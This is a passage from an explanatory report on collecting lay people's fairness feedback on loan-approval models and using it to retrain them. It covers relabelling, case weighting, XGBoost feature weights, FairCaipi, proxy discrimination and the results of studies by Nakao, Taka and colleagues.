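This criterion requires the model to use financial information, ignore gender and age, and give credit history the largest weight. It sets no condition on who gets a loan. The requirement about credit history needs interpretation before anyone can apply it. A feature's weight depends on its units, such as months or years, so the features first need a common scale. Weights can also be negative, and any negative weight is smaller than a positive one. Read literally, the rule would therefore allow another feature to count heavily against applicants.

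Of the 18 rules about features, ten excluded some features from training, and the others set or ranked weights. Several participants were happy for the model to receive gender as long as it had no effect. In a logistic regression, giving a feature zero weight leads to the same decisions as excluding it. But a bank that stops collecting gender can no longer test the model by comparing women's acceptance rate with men's. One participant wanted the bank not to collect such data except for statistics.

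Demographic parity, which nobody chose in the earlier sessions, appeared in three of the combined criteria, always together with counterfactual fairness. Two people wrote all three, so this is weak evidence that demographic parity is popular. But it suggests that some people who reject equal acceptance rates as a complete definition of fairness still want them as part of one.

### Why earlier studies found other preferences

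Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, found that demographic parity, out of four group measures, best matched lay people's judgments. They showed online workers ten fictional people, with colours showing their gender and race, alongside the true outcomes and the predictions of two algorithms that were always equally accurate overall. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory, and a program used each answer to choose the next pair of algorithms. Choosing questions this way took about 20 questions to identify the measure that best fitted a person's choices, whereas choosing them at random would have taken at least 600.

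The researchers ran the test with 100 workers for each of two scenarios, predicting crime and skin cancer. They expected people to want equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. Demographic parity came first in both, even when the researchers explained the other measures and did the calculations for participants.

The study's design explains much of the contrast with the credit studies. Participants knew only each person's gender, race and outcomes, so they could not object to a feature such as the telephone or compare two applicants with similar finances. All four candidate measures compared groups, which ruled out counterfactual fairness and consistency. The question about discrimination also directed attention to groups, whereas the credit studies asked people how they wanted to assess each feature. The study therefore shows that demographic parity beat three other group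 measures when participants knew little beyond group membership and outcomes.

Other researchers have relied on the broader reading. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) measures the fairness of decisions by demographic parity, partly because earlier work had found it closer to lay people's views than other measures. Anyone who chooses a training target on this basis should check which measures the participants were choosing between.

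Preferences also depend on the features in question. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed stakeholders as they explored the data and predictions of a child welfare system. According to Luo and colleagues, these participants chose among three group measures and kept the same preference across protected features, while most credit participants switched. This may be because race and gender raise similar concerns, whereas a telephone and the number of dependants raise concerns that differ from each other.

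Some researchers asked about features or individuals instead. Srivastava and colleagues cite 2018 work by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues on why people consider it unfair to use certain features to predict criminal risk. Participants later expressed similar views in the rules about features that they wrote for credit. Srivastava and colleagues also describe a loan survey by Nripsuta Saxena and colleagues, which compared three definitions of fairness between individuals. People preferred each applicant's chance of approval to be proportional to the chance that the applicant was the best choice. This preference makes fairness depend on merit, which the questions about group rates would not have revealed.

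### When people accept a gap between groups

People may also accept unequal results if they think the groups really differ. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above 70%. In group A, 50 of 100 applicants have a 90% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. In group B, 30 have a 90% chance and 70 have a 40% chance. The lender treats applicants with the same chance identically, yet it accepts 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a demographic parity ratio of 0.60. The equal opportunity difference is also large, at 0.20, because a larger share of group B's eventual repayers have a 40% chance.

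Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. Group measures average over everybody above or below the threshold, including people far from it, so they can differ even when the lender applies the same standard to everyone. A gap therefore does not prove that the lender discriminated, but it does not rule out discrimination either, because past discrimination may have lowered group B's estimated chances.

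Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested how people respond to such differences. Participants read about a cancer prediction system for two racial groups and learned how accurate a separate model for each group would be. They rated three versions of a joint model. One gave both groups the higher accuracy, one gave both the average, and one kept each group's own accuracy. When the separate models were equally accurate, people preferred equal treatment. When the models differed by ten percentage points, the version that kept the gap had the highest average rating. Its lead was statistically significant over the version that gave both groups the average accuracy, but less certain over the one that gave both the higher accuracy.

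The amount of training data for each group also affected the ratings. When the group with less data had the better results, participants rated the unequal version significantly higher in three of four comparisons. When the group with more data had the better results, the ratings did not differ significantly. People seem more willing to accept a gap in results if a shortage of data cannot explain it.

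A model that is 88% accurate for one group and 78% accurate for the other benefits nobody compared with one that is 88% accurate for both. Participants may have preferred the unequal model because they doubted that 88% was achievable for the second group, in which case they were rating how realistic the option was. The participants were also not lay people. Tong and colleagues recruited mainly through a computer science department, graduate housing and data science groups, and 52 of the 85 people whose answers they kept rated their knowledge of machine learning at five or higher out of seven.

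Lay people may reason in a similar way. One participant in the credit sessions wanted decisions to depend on savings and salary but understood why a bank might consider age, because some age groups carry a higher risk. Before collecting feedback, a developer should decide what to tell participants about differences in repayment rates and how the repayment records came about, and tell everyone the same thing.

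### Cultural differences

Nakao and colleagues looked for cultural patterns among their online participants. They used scores for comparing countries that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede first developed from surveys of IBM employees. The scores cover six dimensions, including uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguous situations), indulgence (how freely a society lets people enjoy life) and masculinity (how competitive it is). They gave each participant the scores of their country, usually the one they lived in, and split the participants into those above and below the world average on each dimension.

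Participants from countries with high uncertainty avoidance marked 7.4 loan decisions as unfair on average, compared with 4.5 for the others. Those from countries with low indulgence marked 7.4 as unfair, compared with 5.5. Participants from countries with high masculinity marked 26.3 decisions as fair, compared with 31.1. The team made 18 such comparisons and found five significant differences. Chance alone would produce about one, so some of the differences are probably real, but culture may not be their cause.

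A country's score describes a national tendency. Hofstede warned against using the survey to score individuals, so Nakao and colleagues compared only groups. But nobody measured the participants' own values, so a participant in Portugal counts as 104 on uncertainty avoidance and one in Sweden as 29, whatever their own attitudes. The two countries may also differ in lending practices, incomes or the kind of person who takes online surveys, any of which could affect the marks. Nearly all participants were from Europe and only two were from Asia, so the results cover only a small part of the world's cultures.

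In earlier design workshops in three countries, the researchers found no cultural differences large enough to change the tool, but with so few participants they could have detected only very obvious ones. For now, developers have good reason to recruit from more than one country but little basis for predicting a person's idea of fairness from their nationality.

### Unfair, unaffordable or incorrect

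Many people who mark a loan decision as unfair are thinking about whether the applicant could afford the loan. When Nakao and colleagues asked participants how they had judged the decisions, 26% mentioned affordability, compared with 16% who mentioned equal opportunity and 15% who mentioned fairness between individuals. The four people whom Luo and colleagues excluded from their analysis also reasoned about affordability. Two of them saw this as a form of fairness in its own right, because they thought everyone should pass the same test of ability to pay.

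People who consider whether an applicant can afford a loan can be stricter than the model. Of the 2,637 "unfair" marks in the online loan study, 57.6% were for citizens the model had accepted and 7.9% were for foreigners it had accepted. If a developer responded to each mark by reversing the decision, about 1,700 of the marks would change an acceptance to a refusal. This may surprise people who expect lay feedback to help rejected applicants.

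The remaining marks concerned rejected citizens (20.1%) and rejected foreigners (14.4%). Participants thus objected mostly to acceptances among citizens and to refusals among foreigners. Nakao and colleagues take the marks as a sign that participants noticed the model's bias against foreigners. Participants did judge foreigners' applications unfair more often, in 24% of their marks on average compared with 16% for citizens. But the model also refused foreigners more often, so there were more refusals to object to. Without the number of applications in each of the four categories, it is impossible to tell how much of the pattern reflects concern about discrimination.

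Judging whether a decision is correct is a separate matter again. A refusal can be correct, because the applicant would have defaulted, and still be unfair if the model relied on a postcode. Lay people do not always separate the two. Three of the 18 people who wrote criteria used the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model refuses, without comparing any groups:

False negative rate = creditworthy people refused ÷ all creditworthy people

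Luo and colleagues class this as a fairness criterion because the participants proposed it, but a bank would see it as an ordinary measure of error. What counts as correct also depends on the data. In the online loan study, the model learned from the bank's past decisions to accept or reject applicants, and the data did not record who repaid. A participant who disagreed with the model may have been disagreeing with the bank's staff, and the data could not show who was right.

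An "unfair" mark can therefore have at least five meanings, and each calls for a different follow-up question.

| What the person may mean | What to ask or check |
|---|---|
| The prediction is wrong | What makes you think this applicant would, or would not, repay? Does the data record what happened? |
| The applicant cannot afford the loan | Would you refuse everyone with the same finances? |
| The model used something it should not | Would the same decision be fair if it rested on other information? |
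| A similar applicant received better treatment | Which applicant, and which differences between them matter? |
| The model disadvantages a group | Would you still object if this applicant belonged to another group? |

Only some of these meanings justify changing the recorded outcome. If the complaint is about a feature, the applicant's outcome may be right, and the developer needs to change which features the model uses. If the complaint is about a group, reversing one decision barely affects the pattern of decisions about that group. Asking for a reason would add little work, since participants in the online study marked few decisions as unfair. A short list of reasons next to the button, with space for other answers, would let a developer separate complaints about discrimination from doubts about repayment before training.

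## Turning fairness labels and feature weights into a retrained model

A mark on a screen changes nothing until a developer turns it into something the training program can use. Participants rarely see the choices this involves, although these choices settle how far one person's opinion reaches. The basic procedure starts from a trained model and has six steps:

1. Record each mark with the applicant's features, the model's decision and, if the lender knows it, what happened to the loan.
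2. Relabel the cases that people judged unfair.
3. Decide whether to add the cases they judged fair.
4. Set how much a marked case counts compared with an original one.
5. Train the model again on the combined data.
6. Recompute the decisions for the marked applicants and for the held-out data.

Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Lay User Feedback for Improving AI Fairness*, applied this procedure to marks from 58 people. They trained the original model on Home Credit, a public dataset that records which borrowers had difficulty paying, and added the marked applications as new cases. They built a global model by adding everybody's marks at once. For each personalised model, they added a single person's marks one at a time, in the order that person had made them, and retrained from scratch after each.

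If a marked applicant is already in the training data, the developer should replace the old row so that the same person doesn't appear twice with opposite outcomes. Retraining may not change every marked decision, because the model is fitted to all the cases together. The developer should therefore finish by counting how many marked decisions changed and how many other decisions changed with them.

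### Which outcome to flip

Relabelling an unfair decision means giving the case the opposite outcome. This can mean flipping either the outcome the model predicted or the one the lender recorded, and the two choices give different labels whenever the model was wrong.

| Model's decision | What happened | Label after flipping the prediction | Label after flipping the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Defaulted | Repaid | Repaid |
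| Refuse | Repaid | Repaid | Defaulted |
| Accept | Repaid | Defaulted | Defaulted |
| Accept | Defaulted | Defaulted | Repaid |

In the second row, a participant objects to the refusal of an applicant who had repaid an earlier loan. Flipping the record labels the applicant a defaulter and teaches the model to refuse similar applicants, the opposite of what the participant wanted. Flipping the prediction matches the participant's objection in all four rows.

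Taka and colleagues write only that they flipped the "target value". In their first study, participants judged applications from a part of the dataset without recorded outcomes, so the team must have flipped the model's prediction. In the second study, the applications did have recorded outcomes, and it is unclear which value the team flipped. The second study's model was about 70% accurate on test data. If it was equally accurate on the applications participants saw, flipping the prediction would give a different label from flipping the recorded outcome for about three in ten of them.

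The table also separates marks that correct an error from marks that express a value. When the model was wrong, flipping its prediction produces a label that matches the recorded outcome, which gives the model a true case to train on. The new label contradicts the record only when the prediction was right, so a developer most needs to know the person's reason in those cases.

### Whether to add the decisions people called fair

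A case that someone judged fair enters the training data with its outcome unchanged. Such cases can help the retrained model keep decisions that people approve of. If a participant objects to one refusal but accepts another for a similar applicant, adding both cases lets the model learn from the difference between them.

When no outcome is on record, a decision that a participant approves keeps the model's own prediction as its training label, so the model is retrained on its own output. That approval may be casual, since many participants judged by intuition and under time pressure.

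In their first study, Taka and colleagues got different results when they added both fair and unfair marks than when they added only the unfair ones. In the second study, they removed the option to mark a decision as fair.

### How much five marks should count

Suppose a lender has 10,000 original cases and a participant marks five refusals as unfair. Training programs let a developer give each case a weight, which multiplies the penalty for getting that case wrong:

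Total penalty = Σᵢ (weight of case i × penalty for the error on case i)

If every case has a weight of 1, the five marks make up 0.05% of the total and hardly matter. To give k marks a share s of the total weight against N original cases, each mark needs the weight

Weight of a mark = s/(1 − s) × N/k

For example, the original data might contain a group of 40 similar applicants, 10 of whom repaid, and one of the five marks might fall in this group with its label flipped to "repaid". A simple model predicts the weighted share of repayers and accepts the group if that share is above 50%.

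| Share of total weight for the five marks | Weight of each mark | Predicted chance of repayment in the group | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (unweighted) | 1 | 11/41 = 27% | Refuse |
| 1% | 20 | 30/60 = 50% | On the threshold |
| 10% | 222 | 232/262 = 89% | Accept |
| 50% | 2,000 | 2,010/2,040 = 99% | Accept |

In the last row, each mark counts as much as 2,000 original cases, so one opinion outweighs 30 recorded defaults. The model then predicts that repayment is almost certain for a group in which three quarters defaulted.

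A more flexible model may instead make an exception for the marked applicant alone. Taka and colleagues used XGBoost, which builds a long series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants by yes-or-no questions about their features, and the answers raise or lower the score. By default, XGBoost does not split off a group unless a sum over its cases reaches at least 1. In a yes-or-no prediction, each case adds its weight times p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. An ordinary case, with a weight of 1, adds at most 0.25, so a group needs at least four of them. A marked applicant with a weight of 2,000 can reach the minimum alone. The tree can then isolate that applicant, in which case the correction helps nobody else.

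Taka and colleagues adjusted the weights to "equalize the contributions" of the feedback and the original data, and to compensate for the unequal numbers of good and bad outcomes. They give no formula, but this probably means that the feedback and the original data each carried half the total weight. If they applied the same rule at every step of the personalised models, a participant's first mark would have counted as much as the entire original dataset, and each later mark would have reduced the weight of the earlier ones. Someone who marked five decisions would have had the same total influence on their personalised model as someone who marked fifty.

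Under this rule, adding fair marks also weakens the unfair ones. In the online loan study by Nakao and colleagues, participants marked about four decisions as fair for every unfair one. If the five unfair marks in the example came with 20 fair ones, each mark would weigh 400 instead of 2,000, and the unfair marks together would carry 10% of the total weight instead of 50%. A comparison between adding all marks and adding only the unfair ones therefore also varies the weight of the unfair marks, unless the developer holds it constant.

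No share is correct in general, so a developer can try several, such as 1%, 5% and 20%, and see at which share the marked decisions begin to change and how many unmarked ones change with them. The cases used for this comparison should be separate from those used for the final test.

### Moving a weight in a logistic regression

In a logistic regression, a feature weight is part of the score, so a person who drags a slider changes the calculation directly. Take an applicant with three features and a constant of −0.2:

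| Feature | Value | Original weight | Contribution | Weight after feedback | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (on a common scale) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Years in current job (on a common scale) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Foreign nationality | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Sum with constant | | | −0.3 | | 0.3 |
| Confidence | | | 0.43 (refuse) | | 0.57 (accept) |

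The new weight of −0.3 could be the average of two suggestions, 0 and −0.6. In their online study, Nakao and colleagues likewise averaged the weights that participants suggested for each application, then used the averages to recalculate that application's score and decision. They did not retrain the model, and applications without suggestions kept the original weights.

This shows the effect of the suggestions clearly, but it doesn't produce a single model that a bank could use. If a second foreign applicant had the same income and job history but nobody had reviewed their application, the old weight would still apply, and the bank would refuse this person while accepting the first. A usable version needs one set of weights for everybody, such as the average over all reviewed applications. The developer should also check the constant, which was fitted together with the old weights. Moving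 a large negative weight toward zero without adjusting the constant raises the overall acceptance rate, which the participants may not have intended.

### Moving a slider in XGBoost

When an interface shows a "weight" for each feature in an XGBoost model, the weight summarizes how the model's trees use that feature, and changing it does not change the trees. The trees contain no single weight for income, for example, which may appear in many trees or in none, and may help one applicant and hurt another. ELI5, a software library for explaining models, offers three such summaries: the average improvement when a tree uses the feature, the number of questions that use it, and its average coverage, which is roughly how many cases those questions sort.

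To use the sliders anyway, Taka and colleagues rescaled the values and passed them to an XGBoost setting called feature_weights, which XGBoost's *Python API Reference* lists separately from the case weights discussed above. This setting only changes how likely each feature is to be drawn during column sampling, in which the program draws a random selection of features and looks for the best question among those. Column sampling is off by default, so the program considers every feature each time and the sliders have no effect.

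This has confused programmers too. In the forum thread *Feature_weights does not work as expected*, a user reported setting a feature's weight to zero and still finding the feature in the trees. Another user explained that the weights matter only when sampling is on, and that XGBoost has no coefficient to set.

When sampling is on, the feature weights do take effect, as XGBoost's *Demo for using feature weight to change column sampling* illustrates. The demo has ten features with weights from 0 to 9 and draws two for each question. The program never uses the feature with weight 0 and uses the one with weight 9 most often. But all ten features are random noise, so how often each is used depends only on the draw. With real data, a feature that predicts repayment well will often be used whenever it is drawn, because the program picks the best question among the drawn features.

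Suppose a model has ten equally weighted features, the program draws two per question, and a user halves the weight of car ownership. The chance that the program draws car ownership for a question falls from 20% to about 11%, so over hundreds of questions it will still draw the feature dozens of times. At best, the trees will use car ownership somewhat less often for everybody. Its effect on the applicant on the screen, which the user might have expected to halve, could stay the same or even grow.

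A sampling probability also can't be negative, so it can't express the direction in which a feature should count. In the first study, participants lowered the weight of car ownership by an average of 397%. A reduction of 100% would bring it to zero, so some of them must have dragged the slider well below zero, perhaps because they wanted car ownership to count the other way. The conversion lost this part of their feedback. Some participants also wanted total income to count although its displayed weight was zero, but drawing it more often would not force the trees to use it.

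The loan results for slider feedback therefore need careful interpretation. If sampling was off, the slider values had no effect. Even if it was on, retraining with weights used only cases that had both a mark and suggested weights, and 49 of the 58 participants had supplied both. Any difference from retraining with marks alone could come from using fewer cases.

A developer who wants people to adjust feature weights should use a model that has them, such as logistic regression, which Taka and colleagues suggest as an alternative. With XGBoost, the developer can remove a feature that people reject or add a monotone constraint, for example to ensure that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score.

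### Correcting the explanation with new cases

Sometimes a person agrees with a decision but objects to the reason for it. *FairCaipi* (Heidrich, Slany and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a biology student who is refused credit by a bank. The bank's expert agrees, because the student has no job and too little capital, but sees that the model also counted her gender against her. Relabelling her as creditworthy would teach the model that people without a job or capital are good risks. FairCaipi instead adds to the training data an invented applicant of the other gender with the same finances and the same refusal.

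The method extends an earlier one called CAIPI. In each round, the program trains the model and selects the unlabelled case whose score is closest to the threshold, where the model is least certain. It shows a person the decision and an explanation from SHAP, a technique that divides a prediction into a contribution from each feature. If the prediction is wrong, the person corrects the outcome. If it is right, the person checks whether membership of the disadvantaged group contributed to a refusal, or membership of the favoured group to an acceptance. If either did, the program adds one or more copies of the applicant to the training data, with the protected attribute changed and everything else, including the outcome, unchanged.

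Heidrich and colleagues tested this on the German credit dataset, in which 72% of men and 65% of women have good credit. They started with 550 labelled cases, ran 100 rounds on a pool of 150 more, and tested on the remaining 300. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They compared it with Reweighing, a standard method that weights the training cases to equalise the groups' rates of favourable outcomes.

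| Measure (0 is parity) | Original model | FairCaipi | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in refusal rates | −0.089 | −0.045 | 0.000 |
| Average odds difference, signs kept | −0.157 | −0.091 | −0.182 |
| Equal opportunity difference, signs kept | −0.051 | −0.030 | −0.124 |

FairCaipi improved all three measures, while Reweighing removed the gap in refusal rates but made the other two worse. Heidrich and colleagues also report that FairCaipi made better predictions than Reweighing. The test was small, with about 93 women among the 300 cases, so four decisions would account for the whole improvement in the refusal gap. Each round also added a correctly labelled case, which may explain part of the gain in accuracy.

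This test used a simulated user instead of people. The simulated user supplied the recorded outcomes and applied the definition of a biased explanation without mistakes. About 30 of the 100 rounds led to a corrected explanation. Lay stakeholders would have to read the SHAP explanations themselves, and they might disagree with the definition, which treats gender as a problem only when it works against women.

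In its interactive form, FairCaipi also shows the group measures before and after each correction and warns people when a correction makes the measures worse. Heidrich and colleagues see this as a way to detect human bias. The warning can catch prejudice, but it will also flag someone whose idea of fairness differs from the measures.

### Training only on features that people approve

A developer can also ask people before training which features are fair to use, and leave out those they reject. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed this in 2018. They scored a model by the share of people who consider all of its features fair to use, and looked for the most accurate model that reaches a given score.

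The word "all" makes this stricter than a separate vote on each feature. Suppose ten people judge four features. All ten approve of income and savings, six approve of postcode, and six approve of having a telephone, but only two approve of both postcode and telephone. The accuracies in the table are invented.

| Features in the model | People who approve of all of them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Income, savings | 10 of 10 | 70% |
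| Income, savings, telephone | 6 of 10 | 72% |
| Income, savings, postcode | 6 of 10 | 73% |
| All four | 2 of 10 | 74% |

Each feature has majority support, but most people object to the model that uses all four. A developer who requires approval from at least half of people would choose the model with postcode and lose one percentage point of accuracy.

This approach works with any kind of model and takes little effort from participants, who don't have to judge any applications. It suits people who think fairness depends mainly on what information a bank may use. But approving a feature does not specify how the model may use it. Someone who approves of using age because older applicants have more experience may object when the model counts older age against an applicant.

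### How a proxy can undo the correction

Removing a feature often fails because the model can use a correlated feature as a proxy. A participant in the design workshops by Nakao and colleagues described this from the applicant's side: "you've got a certain postcode so you must be from a certain community". Heidrich and colleagues call the result indirect discrimination, because the features that cause it look neutral.

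Suppose a bank's staff decided on 1,000 past applications from people with identical finances. They accepted 80% of the 500 citizens and 40% of the 500 foreigners, whatever their postcode. Of the citizens, 450 live in the north of the city and 50 in the south. Of the foreigners, 100 live in the north and 400 in the south. A logistic regression learns from these decisions and accepts everyone whose predicted chance of acceptance is above 50%.

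| Model | Citizens accepted | Foreigners accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Uses nationality and postcode | 100% | 0% |
| Nationality removed, model retrained | 90% | 20% |
| Nationality weight set to 0, no retraining | 100% | 100% |

The original model gives postcode no weight because nationality explains the whole difference in acceptance rates between north and south. Staff accepted 73% of applicants from the north and 44% of those from the south, so the model retrained without nationality uses postcode instead. It accepts applicants from the north and refuses those from the south, which means most foreigners still get no loan. It nevertheless passes the simpler test of counterfactual fairness, as did the insurer's model that used car colour.

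Setting the weight to zero without retraining avoids this, because the weight on postcode stays the same. Nakao and colleagues' method has this advantage. In the example, however, the bank would then accept everybody, because the constant still reflects the high acceptance rate for citizens. And if the original model already gave postcode some weight, the disadvantage from postcode would remain.

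FairCaipi may even strengthen a proxy such as region. When it corrects the refusal of a foreigner from the south, it adds to the training data a citizen from the south who was also refused. This weakens the link between nationality and refusal, but gives the model one more refused applicant from the south. Heidrich and colleagues acknowledge that the training data keep every other correlation.

Relabelling can change how a model treats a proxy because it changes the outcomes the model learns from. The model retrained without nationality refuses everyone from the south, where 200 of 450 past applications were accepted, short of the 50% threshold. If participants change 26 of those refusals to acceptances, the rate rises just above 50% and the retrained model accepts all 450, including people whose applications no participant saw.

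Before removing a feature, a developer can check for proxies by trying to predict it from the others. In the example, postcode alone correctly predicts nationality for 850 of the 1,000 applicants. Removing postcode as well would lose no useful information here, but a real postcode may also carry information about property values or local jobs. Participants should know about the correlation before they approve a feature, because someone who sees postcode as a harmless part of an address may answer differently after learning that it reveals most applicants' nationality. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people whether a feature would still be fair to use if it widened the gap between groups.

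## Results of the loan retraining experiments

Three studies have applied lay people's feedback to a loan model and measured the effect on fairness. Nakao and colleagues found that pooled feedback reduced a bias against foreigners. Taka and colleagues then found small improvements in one study and mostly worse results in the next, although participants in the later study could see the effects of their feedback.

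| | Nakao and colleagues | Taka and colleagues, study 1 | Taka and colleagues, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 388, of whom 230 changed weights | 58 | 66 |
| Original model | Logistic regression, trained on 700 decisions | XGBoost, trained on up to 70,000 past loans | XGBoost, trained on 10,000 past loans |
| Applications to review | 300 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Effect of feedback visible | No | No | Yes, after each answer |
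| Features tested for fairness | Nationality | Gender, marital status, age | Gender, marital status, age |

### A bias against foreigners

Nakao and colleagues obtained 1,000 loan decisions from a financial services company. They trained the model on 700 of them and showed participants its decisions on the other 300. In the company's decisions, the demographic parity ratio between foreigners and citizens was 0.854, which met the usual minimum of 0.8. Training widened the gap, and the model's ratio was 0.718, below that minimum. The model also reproduced the company's decisions poorly. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected applications, was 0.618, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

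The 230 people who changed feature weights did so for an average of 3.7 applications. When Nakao and colleagues averaged the suggestions for each application and recalculated the decisions, the ratio rose to 0.814, above the limit but below the company's own 0.854.

The new ratio comes from the same 300 applications that participants had reviewed. Lowering the weight of nationality for one foreign applicant can directly change the decision on that application, which improves the ratio. Nobody tested the new weights on held-out data, so the result does not show how they would affect a bank's future foreign applicants.

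The rise may also depend on very few decisions. Suppose 40 of the 300 applicants were foreigners and the model accepted 80% of citizens. Accepting 26 foreigners instead of 23 would raise the ratio from 0.72 to 0.81.

A higher acceptance rate for everyone could produce the same result. If a model accepts 50% of citizens and 36% of foreigners, the ratio of the two rates is 0.72. Accepting an extra 25% of each group raises the rates to 75% and 61% and the ratio to 0.81, although the gap is still 14 percentage points. Nakao and colleagues report neither the acceptance rates nor the accuracy after the change, so this explanation remains possible.

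### Half the participants made the bias worse

Nakao and colleagues also built a separate model from each person's average weights. Half of these 230 models had a higher ratio than the original model, averaging 0.91, and the other half had a lower one, averaging 0.63. The rises were larger than the falls, so the average over all the models, about 0.77, was higher than the original ratio. But a bank that used one randomly chosen participant's weights would have had an even chance of making the bias worse.

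The weights suggested for nationality did not differ significantly between people who raised the ratio and those who lowered it (p = 0.27). The two groups differed clearly on the applicant's credit risk and the type of loan (p < 0.001 for both), and less clearly on whether the applicant had a joint mortgage (p = 0.039). Nakao and colleagues also report a difference on years of business with the bank, but it is not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.073).

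The ratio may have risen because some participants gave credit risk less weight. Participants who raised the ratio had an average weight of −0.81 for this feature, while those who lowered the ratio had almost identical weights of −1.0, probably because they had left the feature alone. If a poor credit rating counts less against applicants, more people in both groups get loans, and the ratio can rise without anyone correcting the treatment of foreigners.

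Pooling the feedback gave a more consistent result. Nakao and colleagues divided participants into high and low groups on each of the six cultural dimensions and pooled the suggestions within each group. The pooled feedback raised the ratio for all twelve groups, to between 0.792 and 0.888. Three groups ended just below 0.8, and Nakao and colleagues conclude that their feedback did not make the model fair enough. One of the three had a ratio of 0.799, only 0.001 short, and a single different decision among the 300 applications would have changed the ratio by more than that.

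### Small gains from pooled marks

In their first study, Taka and colleagues retrained models using all the fairness marks, only the "unfair" marks, or marks with suggested weights. The table shows the results for the global model.

| Measure | Original | All marks | Unfair marks only | Marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 66.1% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| Demographic parity ratio, gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
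| Demographic parity ratio, marital status | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Demographic parity ratio, age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Equal opportunity difference, gender | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Equal opportunity difference, marital status | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Equal opportunity difference, age | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Average odds difference, gender | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
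| Average odds difference, marital status | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Average odds difference, age | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The demographic parity ratio and the equal opportunity difference improved for every feature with every method, but most of the changes were tiny, and some disappear in rounding. Every ratio stayed below 0.8, and the age group with the lowest acceptance rate was still accepted less than half as often as the group with the highest.

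Using only unfair marks helped most with marital status but also reduced accuracy the most. Accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points, or 2.5% of its original value, which means about 16 more wrong predictions per 1,000 applicants. The ratio for marital status rose by only 0.03, whereas a developer might accept that loss of accuracy for a large gain in fairness.

Other measures got worse. The predictive parity difference, the gap between groups in the share of accepted applicants who repay, grew in seven of the nine combinations. The Theil index, which measures how unequally a model treats individuals, with 0 meaning equal treatment, rose from 0.30 to 0.32 with two of the three methods.

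Participants may not have been trying to change any of these numbers. More people (39) adjusted the weight of car ownership than that of any other feature, and fewer than half adjusted the weight of any given protected feature. In an earlier analysis of the same feedback, Taka and colleagues suggest that the improvements were "happy accidents" that occurred while people were correcting something else.

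### Two analyses of the same feedback

That earlier analysis dates from December 2023, and Taka and colleagues published the figures in the table above in October 2024. Both analyses use the same 58 people's marks and the same three methods, but their results differ on whether the ratio rose or fell.

| Change in demographic parity ratio (2023 analysis / 2024 analysis) | All marks | Unfair marks only | Marks and weights |
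|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | +0.1% / +1.7% | +1.6% / +1.6% | +0.1% / +1.7% |
| Marital status | −3.6% / +1.8% | +5.5% / +4.3% | −3.9% / +2.0% |
| Age | +0.2% / +1.9% | +0.2% / +2.3% | −5.8% / +1.0% |

Three of the nine results changed from a fall to a rise. The equal opportunity difference changed even more, from worsening in five combinations in 2023 to improving in all nine in 2024. Taka and colleagues concluded in 2023 that no measure or feature improved consistently across the three methods, but reported in 2024 that two measures did. They do not explain what changed in the calculation.

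Recalculating with the same feedback turned a fall of 5.8% into a rise of 1.0%. The results therefore depend on details of the analysis, and a rise of one or two per cent is weak evidence that people made the model fairer. In both versions, however, using only the unfair marks improved the demographic parity ratio and the average odds difference for all three features.

### Large percentages from tiny numbers

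Taka and colleagues report most effects as percentage changes from the original model, and these can mislead when the original value is close to zero. Here are three results from the same retrained model in the 2024 analysis, which used only the unfair marks:

| Measure | Before | After | Percentage change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity ratio, marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | +4.3% (better) | 0.03 |
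| Predictive parity difference, gender | 0.02 | 0.03 | +59% (worse) | 0.01 |
| Conditional demographic disparity, age | 0.0004 | 0.001 | +161% (worse) | 0.0006 |

The largest percentage change was in conditional demographic disparity, which changed the least in absolute terms. This metric compares a group's share of refusals with its share of acceptances, within subsets of similar applicants, and should be zero or less. The original model scored 0.0004, so there was almost no disparity to correct. In 2023, the same method had changed the metric by −280% from a similar starting value, which Taka and colleagues called a vast improvement, but both changes were tiny and close to zero.

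The suggested feature weights have the same problem. The average reduction for car ownership went from 397% in the 2023 analysis to 63% in 2024, and the reduction for gender went from 357% to 73%. The later figures are below 100%, so they no longer imply that anyone wanted a weight below zero. In study 2, the average percentage change for gender was infinite because the weight started at zero. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the values before and after, and using percentages only for measures that start well away from zero.

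### One model for each person

Results for the personalised models in study 1 were less encouraging. On average, all three methods improved the demographic parity ratio, the equal opportunity difference and the average odds difference for gender. For marital status, only the equal opportunity difference improved. Taka and colleagues write that two methods slightly improved fairness for age, but their table shows that all three measures got worse with every method.

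Most changes were again small. With unfair marks only, no participant changed the ratio for gender by much more than 1%, and about a quarter of participants lowered it. Most of those who lowered it also lowered the ratios for marital status and age. Taka and colleagues tested whether a participant's age, gender or ethnicity explained the effect of their feedback and found no link, although 58 participants are too few to rule one out.

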